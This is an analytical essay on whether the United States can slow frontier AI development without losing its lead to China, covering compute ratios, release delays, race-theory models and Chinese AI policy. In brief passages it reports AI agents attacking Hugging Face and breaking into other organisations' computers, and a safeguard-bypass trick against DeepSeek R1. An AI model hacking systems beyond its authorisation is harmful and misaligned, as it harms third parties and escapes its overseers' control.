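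These figures are for a single cut, after which compute grows as before. A freeze would shrink the lead further with every month it lasted. If chips account for a factor of four in the 13-fold yearly growth, a laboratory whose compute stopped growing would progress at about 46% of its normal speed, relying only on better methods and data. Its speed might fall further, because researchers need compute to discover new methods. If China kept its full speed, it would close a nine-month gap in about 17 months. It would probably take longer, because China has too few chips to match the growth that American laboratories would be giving up. Even so, a permanent freeze would be much riskier than a large one-time cut.

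The effect of limiting automated research is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how much automation contributes to progress. IFP found mixed evidence in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's tests suggested that progress had sped up starting with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speed-up as of August. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had doubled in a year, which suggests that automation now matters more.

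An outright ban could therefore be dangerous if China ignored it. Suppose automation doubled China's speed to two steps a month while the ban held the United States at one. China would close a nine-step gap in nine months. It would have to do much of this through original research, which is difficult with few chips. But coding is the skill China has copied most, so it may already be able to begin automating.

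IFP proposes a limit that would apply only if the danger materialised. The government would first identify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, it would have incentives to move staff and compute into other work, such as making models safer, strengthening society's defences or bringing existing AI to more users. IFP thinks AI could still improve much faster under this system than it does today. The limit would impose almost no burden until a company crossed a threshold, but the United States would then be slowing down when speed was most valuable.

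### Longer delays before release

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, laboratories keep developing models at full speed but test them for longer before releasing them. ChinaTalk doesn't call this pacing, because capabilities inside the laboratories grow as fast as before. But Chinese laboratories would have to wait longer for new models to copy. If drafting gains them about six months and American laboratories hold their models back for an extra six months, the balance between the two countries might hardly change.

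The public rankings would change, though. If American laboratories were nine months ahead but waited two months to release their models, their public lead would be seven months. Waiting another six months would shrink it to one month, and a strong Chinese release could easily take first place. Their true lead would remain nine months, because they would still have the same unreleased models.

Chinese progress would then slow as laboratories had fewer sources to draw on. If they fell back to seven months behind the public American models, they would be 15 months behind the unreleased ones. But ChinaTalk estimates that they would trail by only 13 or 14 months without any help, so the true lead should settle somewhere between nine and 14 months. That range fits ChinaTalk's conclusion that release delays would probably preserve the true lead and might widen it.

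The conclusion depends on Chinese laboratories learning mainly from released models. Spies and former employees can take secrets before a release, and a longer delay gives thieves more time to steal an unreleased model. Release delays should therefore come with better security.

ChinaTalk also expects American companies to lose sales, though it doubts that all the lost revenue would go to Chinese competitors. Revenue helps pay for chips, so a delay long enough to reduce it might eventually shrink the compute advantage too. The delays would also matter more if winning means having the world run on American AI than if it means training the strongest model.

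Longer testing before release protects best against misuse by customers and much less against accidents inside a laboratory. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were running on unreleased models. IFP also warns that a company whose internal models are far ahead of public ones may gain a great deal of economic power or an advantage in fields such as hacking and persuasion. ChinaTalk suggests combining release delays with limits on compute or automated research, which would address the internal risks but give up some of the lead.

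### Parrack's argument that pacing is affordable

Parrack assumes that pacing would make AI safer and asks whether the United States could do it without being overtaken. He uses "pacing" to mean holding frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that laboratories use for it, while companies continue to deploy AI. He concludes that the United States could do this because its real advantage is its lead of several years in compute, not its lead of a few months in research.

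His argument is clearest for a single American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. If the two had equally good models, the American laboratory could match its rival's research with about 29% of its own compute, leaving 71% for safety, security and customers. If it instead used twice as much compute for research as its rival, that would take 57% of its compute and leave 43% for other work. By the square-root rule that Parrack's figures fit, its research would then be about 1.4 times as fast as its rival's, so it would pull ahead.

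Copying makes a slowdown riskier for the United States. The gap between the two countries has stayed roughly the same for years, so the extra research that American laboratories do has only been enough to offset what China copies. If an American laboratory cut its research to the Chinese level, it would match only what China can do by itself, and China would still gain on it by copying until the two were nearly level. Matching China's spending would work once copying had largely stopped. Until then, the United States would need to spend more, and nobody knows whether twice China's spending would be enough.

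Parrack argues, in response to concerns about theft and copying, that pacing would give laboratories time to improve their security. That is a good reason to improve security before slowing down, because a laboratory whose secrets are still easy to steal would give its rival extra time to take them.

He also argues that pacing might not reduce overall speed. Runners in a long race finish sooner if they don't sprint at the start, and OpenAI's hurry has already led to setbacks that delayed it by weeks to months. The company has since notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Steadier work might have avoided some of these problems. But avoiding delays of weeks to months would offset only a mild slowdown, and some accidents would happen at any speed.

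If the two countries' models became equally good, the United States could still run far more AI, and Parrack shows that this advantage could exceed the nine-to-one ratio in total compute. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine. If each uses half a unit for research, China has half a unit left and the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much. That would allow several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker, with plenty left for the economy. The ratio of 17 assumes that all American laboratories together use only as much compute for research as China does. If five laboratories each matched the whole Chinese effort, the ratio would fall to 13.

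### Three ways the plan could fail

Parrack considers three objections to his case: China might pool its compute while the United States couldn't, export controls might fail, and the United States might lose its lead by accident.

If China pooled its compute in a single national project, individual American laboratories would have much less to spare. Parrack says each of them could match half of China's compute with a small fraction of its own, which holds if China's half is spread over several companies. But half of China's chips at the end of 2025 came to about 1 million H100-equivalents, which was nearly 60% of OpenAI's compute and more than 80% of Anthropic's. Neither laboratory could have matched a single project of that size and still had much left for safety. The United States as a whole would have had plenty, so Parrack's argument still holds for the country, but its laboratories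 would need some way to share the work. According to The New Indian Express, Amodei wants an exemption from competition law so that laboratories can agree to limit the rate of progress. A similar exemption could let them pool safety research.

The failure of export controls would do more damage, because everything else in the plan depends on extra compute. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander cites projections of how much compute each country would add during 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at the usual rate, it would add ten times as much, and if Washington also allowed large sales of advanced chips to China, only about 1.7 times. In one scenario, China would add more than the United States. These are yearly additions, so the ratio of total compute would change more slowly. But if that ratio fell to 1.7, compute would give the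 United States a lead of only 2.5 to four months, and an American laboratory that slowed down could soon be behind.

This means that a slowdown should depend on the controls continuing to work. It isn't entirely an objection to pacing, since the United States would also lose most of its advantage if it sold the chips and raced. Amodei backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills to restrain China, and thezvi agrees with him.

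The United States might also fall behind without realising it. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) observes that Chinese laboratories seem to be keeping their best models proprietary. If they also began holding models back from the public, outsiders would find it much harder to tell how far behind the laboratories were. Even public models' capabilities are hard to measure precisely. Epoch's uncertainty range for Alibaba's Qwen3 was equivalent to about five months of progress at the 2025 pace.

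The United States could recover from a mistake, because pacing leaves its chips in place. It could move them back to research within weeks and, at the research speed Parrack estimates, rebuild a six-step lead in about seven months. But a Chinese government that was briefly ahead might do something irreversible before then, so the United States would need a safety margin. If its estimate of the gap could be wrong by three months and its laboratories needed two months to return to full speed, it could safely give up only four months of a nine-month lead. The margin would be smaller if intelligence agencies collected more information on foreign AI development and found ways to monitor compute without another country's cooperation, as IFP recommends.

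### Burning the lead

To "burn" a lead is to use it to improve safety. The leading country develops AI quickly until its systems are nearly dangerous, then slows down or stops, does as much safety work as it can, and resumes before its rival catches up. Parrack uses the term for the United States giving up part of its lead to improve safety and security, and Leopold Aschenbrenner had much the same idea in 2024.

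A country with a lead has reason to save it for a later slowdown, because researchers can learn more about the risks from today's models than from those of 2023, and future models should be better still, both as objects of study and as research assistants. But a country that waits might lose its lead to espionage, or find that automated research is moving too fast for anyone to recognise the dangerous stage in time. Once it has used up its lead by slowing down, it also has no time left to deal with the next danger unless it speeds up again or reaches an agreement with its rival.

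AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a much longer delay. In its "Plan A" scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as the least bad plan it knows of, not as a prediction. No plausible lead would let the United States delay for ten years alone without being overtaken. In the earlier example, it could give up nine months of progress, or 18 if half of China's speed came from drafting, so a delay as long as Plan A's requires China to slow down too.

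The slowdown the United States could make alone without being overtaken may also be too small to make AI safe. Häggström compares AI companies to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he thinks the driver has to stop. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing down to 50, but changed the figure to 85 after the November essay gave details of what Anthropic would do.

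### What do safety rules cost?

Most of the safety rules that American lawmakers have passed or seriously considered would slow development much less than pacing would. Alexander estimates, from a short calculation, that they add 1–2% to training costs. Two nonprofits that test AI models, METR and Apollo Research, had yearly budgets of roughly $5 million and $15 million. He assumed a company such as OpenAI would spend $25 million running similar tests itself. He thought training GPT-6 would probably cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add about 0.1%. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the true figure closer to 1%. He added another 1% for outside audits and chip-tracking technology, which safety advocates were likely to ask for next.

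By the conversion rule, 2% of a laboratory's compute is worth three to five days. Alexander also considered a case in which his estimate was ten times too low and there were ten such regulations. Together, these would double the cost of training, equivalent to losing three to five months. That delay could decide a close race, but both assumptions are extreme.

Alexander's estimate doesn't cover the waiting period in Amodei's proposed law. A single 60-day wait could be more than ten times the burden of all the rules it does cover. Evidence that audits and disclosure are a small burden is therefore little help in judging whether compulsory pacing would be.

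Some safety rules might help the United States stay ahead. California's SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect the weights of unreleased models. Precautions that stop a model from escaping also make it harder for spies to steal, and chip tracking would help against smuggling. Alexander argues that modest rules now could prevent a panicked overreaction after an accident. IFP similarly worries about bans on new data centres, which would slow research and also stop people from using the chips for anything else. The benefits of better security and of avoiding an overreaction are hard to measure, but either would only have to add a few days to the US lead to offset the delay caused by the rules.

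### The case against slowing down alone

The best argument against a unilateral slowdown starts with how little anyone knows about the quantities in these calculations. If China's speed hardly depended on following American advances, a slowdown designed to last two or three years could put China ahead in half that time. If Chinese spies had already taken the best American models, the United States would have no lead to give up. And a country that automates its research gets faster as it advances, so months lost early on might be impossible to recover. Anthropic argues in its paper that extra compute leads to better algorithms, and that this effect will strengthen as models do more of the research. A country with more compute would therefore lose more by waiting than today's gap suggests.

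Even a short Chinese lead could harm the United States. Anthropic thinks a government could put a new military capability into use within weeks, and cites its own Claude Mythos Preview as an example of why early access matters. With the model's help, Firefox's developers fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built an equivalent model first, the Chinese government would have learned of such flaws first and could have used them to break into American infrastructure.

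A slowdown meant to improve safety could also undermine it. Anthropic argues that a close race puts more pressure on laboratories to skip precautions and makes governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also considers Chinese laboratories less careful. Only three of 13 leading ones had published any safety test results as of last year. In American government tests, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. And if a laboratory publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove the safeguards. By this argument, a slowdown that let China catch up would make the race closer and strengthen the less careful laboratories.

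Much of Anthropic's argument is persuasive, though the company sells AI and has an interest in the United States staying ahead. The argument is stronger against some slowdowns than others. Audits that cause a few days' delay wouldn't let China catch up, and longer testing before release might not help China at all. A fixed pause of a year or more that continued whatever China did would seriously risk losing a lead of about nine months. The comparison of safety practices also became less one-sided in the summer of 2026, when American AI agents broke into other organisations' computers.

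The value of a lead for safety also depends on whether the leader ever uses it to slow down. If the United States must never give up a month of its lead, its laboratories will reach dangerous systems as fast as they can, however far ahead they are. Bauschard agrees that the country can't simply stop while China continues, but asks why a marginal advantage in frontier models should amount to military domination when industry, energy, alliances and logistics also count. If being a few months behind would be tolerable, the United States could take more risk with its lead than Amodei's condition permits. If a few months would be decisive because AI was improving itself, being overtaken would do far more harm, but so would losing control of the leading system.

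## Does a country that is behind have less reason to race?

A country that is behind may have less to gain from racing than a country that is ahead. If so, the United States could slow down somewhat without prompting China to speed up. The usual objection to an American slowdown, however, assumes that China wants to reach transformative AI first and would speed up if it saw an opening. Economists have studied this question since the early 1980s, mainly by modelling companies that race for a patent, and AI researchers have built their own models since 2013. Depending on the model, the competitor that is behind gives up, follows the leader or takes reckless risks.

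### Odds, price and a joint pause

A country that is far behind may have less reason to race because its odds are poor. Suppose an extra $10 billion would raise a country's chance of winning from 45% to 55% in a close race, but only from 1% to 2% if it were far behind. The gain would be a tenth as large, so the country might prefer to spend the money on something else. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, write that countries may learn they are far behind and concede the race, which lowers the risk of a disaster. But a country that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and too little in safety.

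They may also mean that following takes fewer resources than leading, which ChinaTalk compares to drafting. But this is a reason not to lead, not a reason to go slowly, because a follower saves most by staying close behind.

In the last version, a laggard that will probably lose anyway gives up little by accepting a joint pause. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they aren't building bombs. When the rewards for being ahead are high, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the two countries is moderate. Presumably a laggard that is nearly level won't give up its chance of winning, and a leader that is very far ahead sees no need to share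 its discoveries.

### What patent races show

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues asked when a small lead is enough to make a rival quit. They found that it depends on whether the follower can leapfrog, meaning become the favourite before the race is over. If the leader can make sure of staying the favourite to the end, the follower should drop out at once, even if it could still win by luck and its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's.

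This result assumes that the research would be profitable for one company but not for two that both continued to the end, so one of them must eventually quit. The company with more experience will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable regardless of what its rival does. The rival would have to quit then, so it saves money by quitting now.

In another version of the model, companies advance in steps, and a laggard's behaviour can change sharply with the size of the gap. For example, suppose a patent is worth $100 million. In each period, a company can stay where it is for free, take one step for $8 million or take two steps for $20 million. It learns what its rival did only after the period ends.

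If both companies have three steps left, both hurry. Each spends $40 million over two periods for an even chance at the patent, so each expects to make $10 million.

If the leader has three steps left and the laggard has five, the laggard quits. It could spend $20 million on two steps, but the leader would take at least one, and the laggard would still be behind. With its rival gone, the leader slows to one step per period, spends $24 million and keeps $76 million.

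If the leader has three steps left and the laggard has four, each company has to guess the other's move. The laggard can draw level by taking two steps if the leader takes one, but not if the leader takes two. With these numbers, the leader takes one step two-thirds of the time. The laggard quits about 90% of the time and otherwise takes two steps.

A lead of two steps is decisive here because a company can gain only one step on its rival before the rival notices. The longer companies can hide their work, the larger the gap a laggard can hope to close. If they could see each other's work immediately, even a tiny lead would make the laggard quit. In AI, secrecy therefore gives a laggard a reason to keep going.

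A country that is behind may also overtake the leader by luck. Fudenberg and his co-authors describe a race with two stages, in which a company must make a preliminary invention before it can work on the final design. A less experienced company might make that invention first and force the leader out of the race. An unexpected new way to train models could similarly put China ahead in AI, though probably not for long, since American laboratories could follow a Chinese breakthrough as quickly as DeepSeek followed OpenAI's o1.

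A more valuable prize gives a laggard more reason to race only if it still has a chance of winning. Doubling the value of the patent wouldn't bring back a company that was two steps behind, because it still couldn't win. But if the laggard could win by luck, a large enough prize would make it worth carrying on despite poor odds. If transformative AI is the greatest prize in history, as some politicians describe it, a country that is behind might never drop out.

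*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) finds that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. The side that starts closer to the finish doesn't always win, because the result also depends on how much each side values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. A country that is behind but cares much more about winning could therefore be the one that stays in the race.

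Progress in that model is predictable. When the same economists added technological uncertainty in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), they found that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that efforts increase as the gap narrows. This supports the claim that a laggard has less reason to race, but it also implies that a leader that slowed down enough to shrink its lead would give its rival a reason to speed up.

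A company that loses a patent race may get nothing for its research, but a company with the second-best AI model can still find customers. Alibaba, for example, can sell access to a model that is seven months behind the frontier. So a Chinese laboratory could give up on being first without developing AI more slowly.

### When a laggard can cut corners

Competitors in a patent race go faster by spending more money. A country racing to build a dangerous technology can also go faster by taking fewer precautions, and its rival suffers too if something goes wrong.

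*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

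Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by reducing its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth about s − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The laggard therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

s ≤ Δ / e

The leader chooses the highest safety level that satisfies this condition. With a gap of 0.3 and maximum enmity, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the chance of a disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity raises the safety level to 0.6 and reduces the chance of a disaster to 40%. If the gap is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe.

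In this model, a larger gap always makes the race safer because the laggard has less to gain from taking risks. The laggard never wins, but it is still dangerous because its willingness to take risks forces the leader to hurry.

Knowing more about the teams' capabilities can increase the danger. For two fully hostile teams with capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give no chance of a disaster if neither team knows any team's capability, including its own. The chance is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both teams know both capabilities. Although a team that learns it is far ahead can relax, two teams that learn they are close have a strong reason to cut corners.

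*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working paper marked as preliminary, reaches a different conclusion about the gap. In its model, a country's knowledge grows by chance through three levels. At any time, the country can wait, use a modest version of the technology that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. Using the most powerful version makes the country more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster unless it has reached the highest level of knowledge. The payoff is 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster. The model assumes that e is less than 1, so losing is always better than a disaster.

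A simplified case shows when a country that is behind would gamble. Suppose the leader will certainly win unless the laggard acts now, and a rushed attempt has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If the attempt has no effect, the laggard loses.

| Cost of losing | Chance that rushing wins | Value of waiting | Value of rushing | Laggard's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20% | −0.60 | −0.52 | Rushes |
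| 0.6 | 5% | −0.60 | −0.61 | Waits |
| 0.3 | 20% | −0.30 | −0.31 | Waits |

A country that is behind gambles on a risky technology only if it would hate to lose and has a reasonable chance of winning. According to the abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. A highly hostile laggard that is closer to the leader is willing to cut corners on safety. Catching up can make the race safer in that case, because the laggard can then achieve the same performance with less risk.

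Stafford and his co-authors compare the competing countries to runners near the end of a race. A runner far behind gives up, and one who is neck and neck has too much to lose by cutting a corner. A runner slightly behind can win only by cutting one. The leading country may then take more risks too, to finish before the country behind it causes a disaster.

The two models give different answers because they differ on whether a laggard can still win. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader that knows the size of its lead can always choose a safety level that keeps it ahead. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the laggard can succeed with an inferior version before the leader finishes. The second assumption seems more realistic if a rushed AI system could give a country a decisive military advantage. If that advantage required the best system, a laggard would gain little by using a worse one early.

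### A model of a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent model that applies directly to a pause. It examines when stopping the race towards superintelligence would be in two rival countries' own interest. The preprint hasn't undergone peer review, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

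Each country can race or pause, and the outcome depends on four quantities. The capability gap, Δ, combines advantages such as compute, research progress and wealth, and is zero if the countries are level. Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects how little anyone knows about whether and how superintelligence can be built. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where second place is as good as first, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The harm from losing control, C, is measured on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1, and it can exceed 1 because a catastrophe could be much worse than a victory is good.

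If both countries make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.72. This is a logistic curve. It starts at 50% when the countries are level and approaches 100% as the gap grows, more slowly if uncertainty is high.

A country that pauses has a safety level of 1, so it never loses control if it wins. One that races has a safety level of 0.85, so it has a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes this bad. In return for this risk, a country that races against a rival that has paused gains an extra 0.15 on the scale that measures the gap.

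If s is a country's own safety level and r is its rival's, the expected value of its choice is

chance of winning × [s − (1 − s) × C] + chance of losing × [r × (1 − W) − (1 − r) × C]

The cost C appears in both halves because both countries suffer if either loses control.

For example, suppose the gap is 0.2, the uncertainty is 0.1, the winner's advantage is 1 and the harm from losing control is 2. If both countries pause, the leader has an 88% chance of winning and the laggard has a 12% chance. If only the laggard races, its chance rises to 38%. Winning by racing carries a 15% chance of losing control, so it is worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 2, or 0.55. Racing is therefore worth 0.38 × 0.55, or 0.21, to the laggard. The other values follow in the same way.

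| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | Leader 0.88, laggard 0.12 | Leader 0.51, laggard 0.21 |
| Leader races | Leader 0.53, laggard −0.26 | Leader 0.45, laggard −0.20 |

Roussel and his co-authors describe four situations. In Subversion, the leader does better by pausing and the laggard by racing, whatever the other does. In Preemption, the only stable outcome is that both race, and in Safe Harmony, the only one is that both pause. In Trust, each country pauses if it is confident that the other will too, and races otherwise.

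The next table uses the paper's formulas to show which costs of losing control lead to each situation, again with an uncertainty of 0.1 and a winner's advantage of 1.

| Gap | Preemption: both race | Trust: both pause if confident | Subversion: only the laggard races | Safe Harmony: both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
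| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |
| 0.5 | Never | Never | Below 4.1 | Above 4.1 |

A larger gap makes the leader readier to pause but has the opposite effect on the laggard. If the leader has paused, the laggard will pause too only if

C ≥ W × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × P / 0.15 − 1

where P is the leader's chance of winning when both make the same choice. The wider the gap, the higher P is, and the more the laggard must fear a catastrophe before it stops.

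Poor odds need not discourage a laggard from racing. A racing country can lose control of superintelligence only if it builds it first, so a laggard that is unlikely to win is also unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its poor odds therefore reduce both the danger and the benefit of racing, and its incentive depends on the proportional increase in its chance of winning. In the example, a laggard that races alone roughly triples its chance, from 12% to 38%, while a leader that races alone raises its chance only from 88% to 97%.

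But the model leaves out the cost of effort, which is what makes laggards quit in patent races. With a gap of 0.5 and the other values unchanged, racing improves the laggard's position by only about 0.01, or 1% of the value of a safe victory. With a gap of 0.2, the improvement is 0.09. If racing cost the laggard 2% of that value, it would give up at the larger gap but not at the smaller one. Poor odds are therefore a reason not to race when the gap is very large and racing costs more than the country would spend on AI anyway.

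The New Indian Express uses the model to criticise Dario Amodei's plan, which it reads as Subversion, with the leader pausing and using export controls to keep the laggard from catching up. It points out that Subversion ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. This is consistent with the model's formulas, in which fewer chips would widen the gap and raise the laggard's threshold for pausing. Export controls could still protect the leader, because a racing laggard's chance of beating a leader that has paused falls from 38% to 3% when the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.5.

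The laggard would be easier to dissuade from sprinting if losing were less harmful. With a gap of 0.2, cutting the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the laggard's threshold from 3.6 to 2.2. Greater doubt about whether superintelligence is possible also helps, because a sprint then does less to improve the laggard's odds. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the threshold to 1.6.

Roussel and his co-authors argue that countries are becoming more afraid of losing control, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite open letters, government safety institutes and polls, including one from 2023 in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. But the polls mostly covered Americans. In Subversion, the laggard's fears decide whether the race ends, and American opinion is weak evidence of those fears.

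In the model's example, the laggard is much better off if both countries pause than if both race, so it has good reason to sign an agreement to pause. But it would do even better by breaking the agreement while the leader keeps it. The leader couldn't credibly threaten to start racing in response, because it would still do better by pausing. An agreement would therefore need inspections and some other penalty for cheating.

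However, "pause" here means a slower, safer race that one country still wins. A real moratorium would stop anyone from winning and freeze the balance of power, which could suit a laggard much better. In the example, the laggard would give up a 12% chance of victory to avoid an 88% chance of being dominated.

The model also treats the race as a single decision that ends when one country succeeds. In practice, a country that is behind could agree to a pause, watch what the leader does and change its mind.

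### Theft, sabotage and threats

A country that can't win by doing more research could still draw level with the leader immediately by stealing its model weights. In the patent example, two level companies both put as much effort as they can into research. So even a country that is far behind may have reason to keep building data centres and training researchers if it expects to steal a model later.

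A country that is behind could also hold the leader back. Suppose the United States and China each advance one step a month. A cyberattack that stopped American research for two months would narrow the gap by two steps. To gain two steps through research alone, China would have to advance about 17% faster than the United States for a year, which would be difficult with far fewer chips.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of sabotage could prevent a race altogether. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, modelled on mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. If one country makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a country that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it, and could then undermine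 its rivals' security, or lose control and endanger everyone. Its rivals are in danger either way, so they have reason to stop the project, and the threat of sabotage might be enough to deter it.

If MAIM works, the country that is behind doesn't need to race because it can stop the leader from winning. The leader also has less reason to race, because trying to pull decisively ahead would invite an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that both sides would then slow down.

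They doubt that the arrangement would last. A large project with government backing might be hard to hack, and better surveillance could make secret sabotage harder. If only a missile strike remained, the standoff would become dangerously unstable. The lagging country would have to choose between accepting defeat and starting a war, perhaps without knowing how close the leader was to success. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney go further in a reply titled "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work", which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites.

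In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. They seem right about the motive, but a country that wants to stop its rival may not be able to do so easily. It would also have to worry about retaliation from a rival with more capable AI hackers.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason to doubt the nuclear comparison. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the value of victory exceeds

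(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

where I is the cost of attacking, D is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used. If I is 1 and D is 100, victory must be worth at least 102 when the attack has a 50% chance of success, but 910 when the chance is 10%. A country that can retaliate reliably is therefore safe to wait. The paper argues that a country that loses the race to AGI can't retaliate, because the winner dominates it completely. The loser also suffers if the winner loses control of its AI.

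MAIM is meant to avoid this by having the laggard act before the leader has won. But that gives the laggard a deadline, and the more decisive it expects victory to be, the more reason it has to attack early. Mateusz, in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, warns that a country unsure of winning might attack its rival first, and that even the likely winner might do so to remove the remaining risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war. Because China is close to Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, it could threaten the American compute lead without using AI.

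### When a laggard would hold back

A country that is behind has less reason to race if it can't overtake the leader, if racing costs much more than the AI development it would do anyway, and if it could accept losing. China probably can't overtake the United States at present, as long as progress depends on compute. The American lead is longer than laboratories usually wait before releasing a model, so secrecy alone probably wouldn't put China ahead. China also has only a small fraction of the compute, so it would struggle to sustain a burst of rapid development. Research automation or the theft of a model could change this quickly.

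Racing is also expensive, but only the extra cost of trying to be first should discourage a country that is behind. Chinese companies have commercial reasons to build better models whether or not they can overtake American ones. Poor odds of winning are therefore more likely to prevent a crash programme than to slow ordinary development. Ordinary development is enough to shorten the lead if the United States slows down and copying continues.

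The hardest condition to judge is whether China could accept losing. If both governments believed that the winner would control the world, a country far behind might prefer sabotage to research, and a country close behind might rush out a system before it was safe. A government that expected to get most of AI's benefits even in second place would have little reason to do either.

How far the leader slows down also matters. A modest slowdown that leaves the gap wide gives the laggard little new reason to race, but one that nearly closes the gap could make the laggard a serious contender. Export controls could keep the gap wide, but they might also convince the laggard that the leader means to dominate it. All three of the AI models predict that the race would be less dangerous if the loser had less to lose. The leader could therefore offer to share AI's benefits or promise not to use its lead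 for military coercion, though the laggard would have to believe it.

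## Is China racing to build transformative AI?

The answer depends partly on whether "China" means the state or its companies. The government plans mainly for wide use of AI and for Chinese-made chips, while several Chinese laboratories say they want to build AGI. According to the theory of technology races, a country with poor odds of winning should avoid a crash programme but continue ordinary development, and China has roughly done that so far. It is much less clear what China would do if the United States slowed down or if transformative AI looked close.

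### What the state plans and pays for

The AI Plus initiative, which the State Council published in August 2025, aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to Vedomosti's *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026). Local governments have set similar targets. Chongqing, a municipality of more than 30 million people, wants over 90% adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2030, along with core "intelligent economy" industries worth 250 billion yuan (about $35 billion), according to the municipal government's five-year AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026). Qian warns that Americans often mistake such ambitions for achievements. The targets are good evidence of officials' aims, but not of how much factories and hospitals use AI.

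AGI gets far less attention. The draft national plan for 2026–2030 went to the legislature in March 2026. In it, officials proposed to "explore development paths" for AGI, after a list of other technologies that included AI agents and robots, according to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, so the proposal may be less ambitious than it sounds in English. Under either meaning, a proposal to explore paths to AGI falls far short of a commitment to build it first.

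The legislature has since approved the plan. The plan groups AI with quantum computing, biotechnology and energy, and calls for better AI chips, software for those chips and research on new model designs, according to AI News' *China's five-year plan details the targets for AI deployment* (2026). A government would want all of these whether it cared more about using AI in factories or about building frontier models.

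By 2030 Beijing wants AI to be a $100 billion industry and to add more than $1 trillion of value in other industries, according to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025). Officials therefore hope to gain ten times as much from using AI as from selling it. The state's own spending is modest by American standards. RAND describes an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups, compared with the $100–500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. But private companies do most of China's AI development, so state spending is a poor measure of the national effort.

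Beijing's discouragement of Nvidia H200 purchases also suggests that China isn't racing to build transformative AI. A government that expected the technology within two or three years would have a strong reason to take every chip it could get and pursue self-sufficiency later. It might still refuse the chips if it thought Washington could cut off the supply at a critical moment, so the decision doesn't prove that Chinese leaders expect slow progress.

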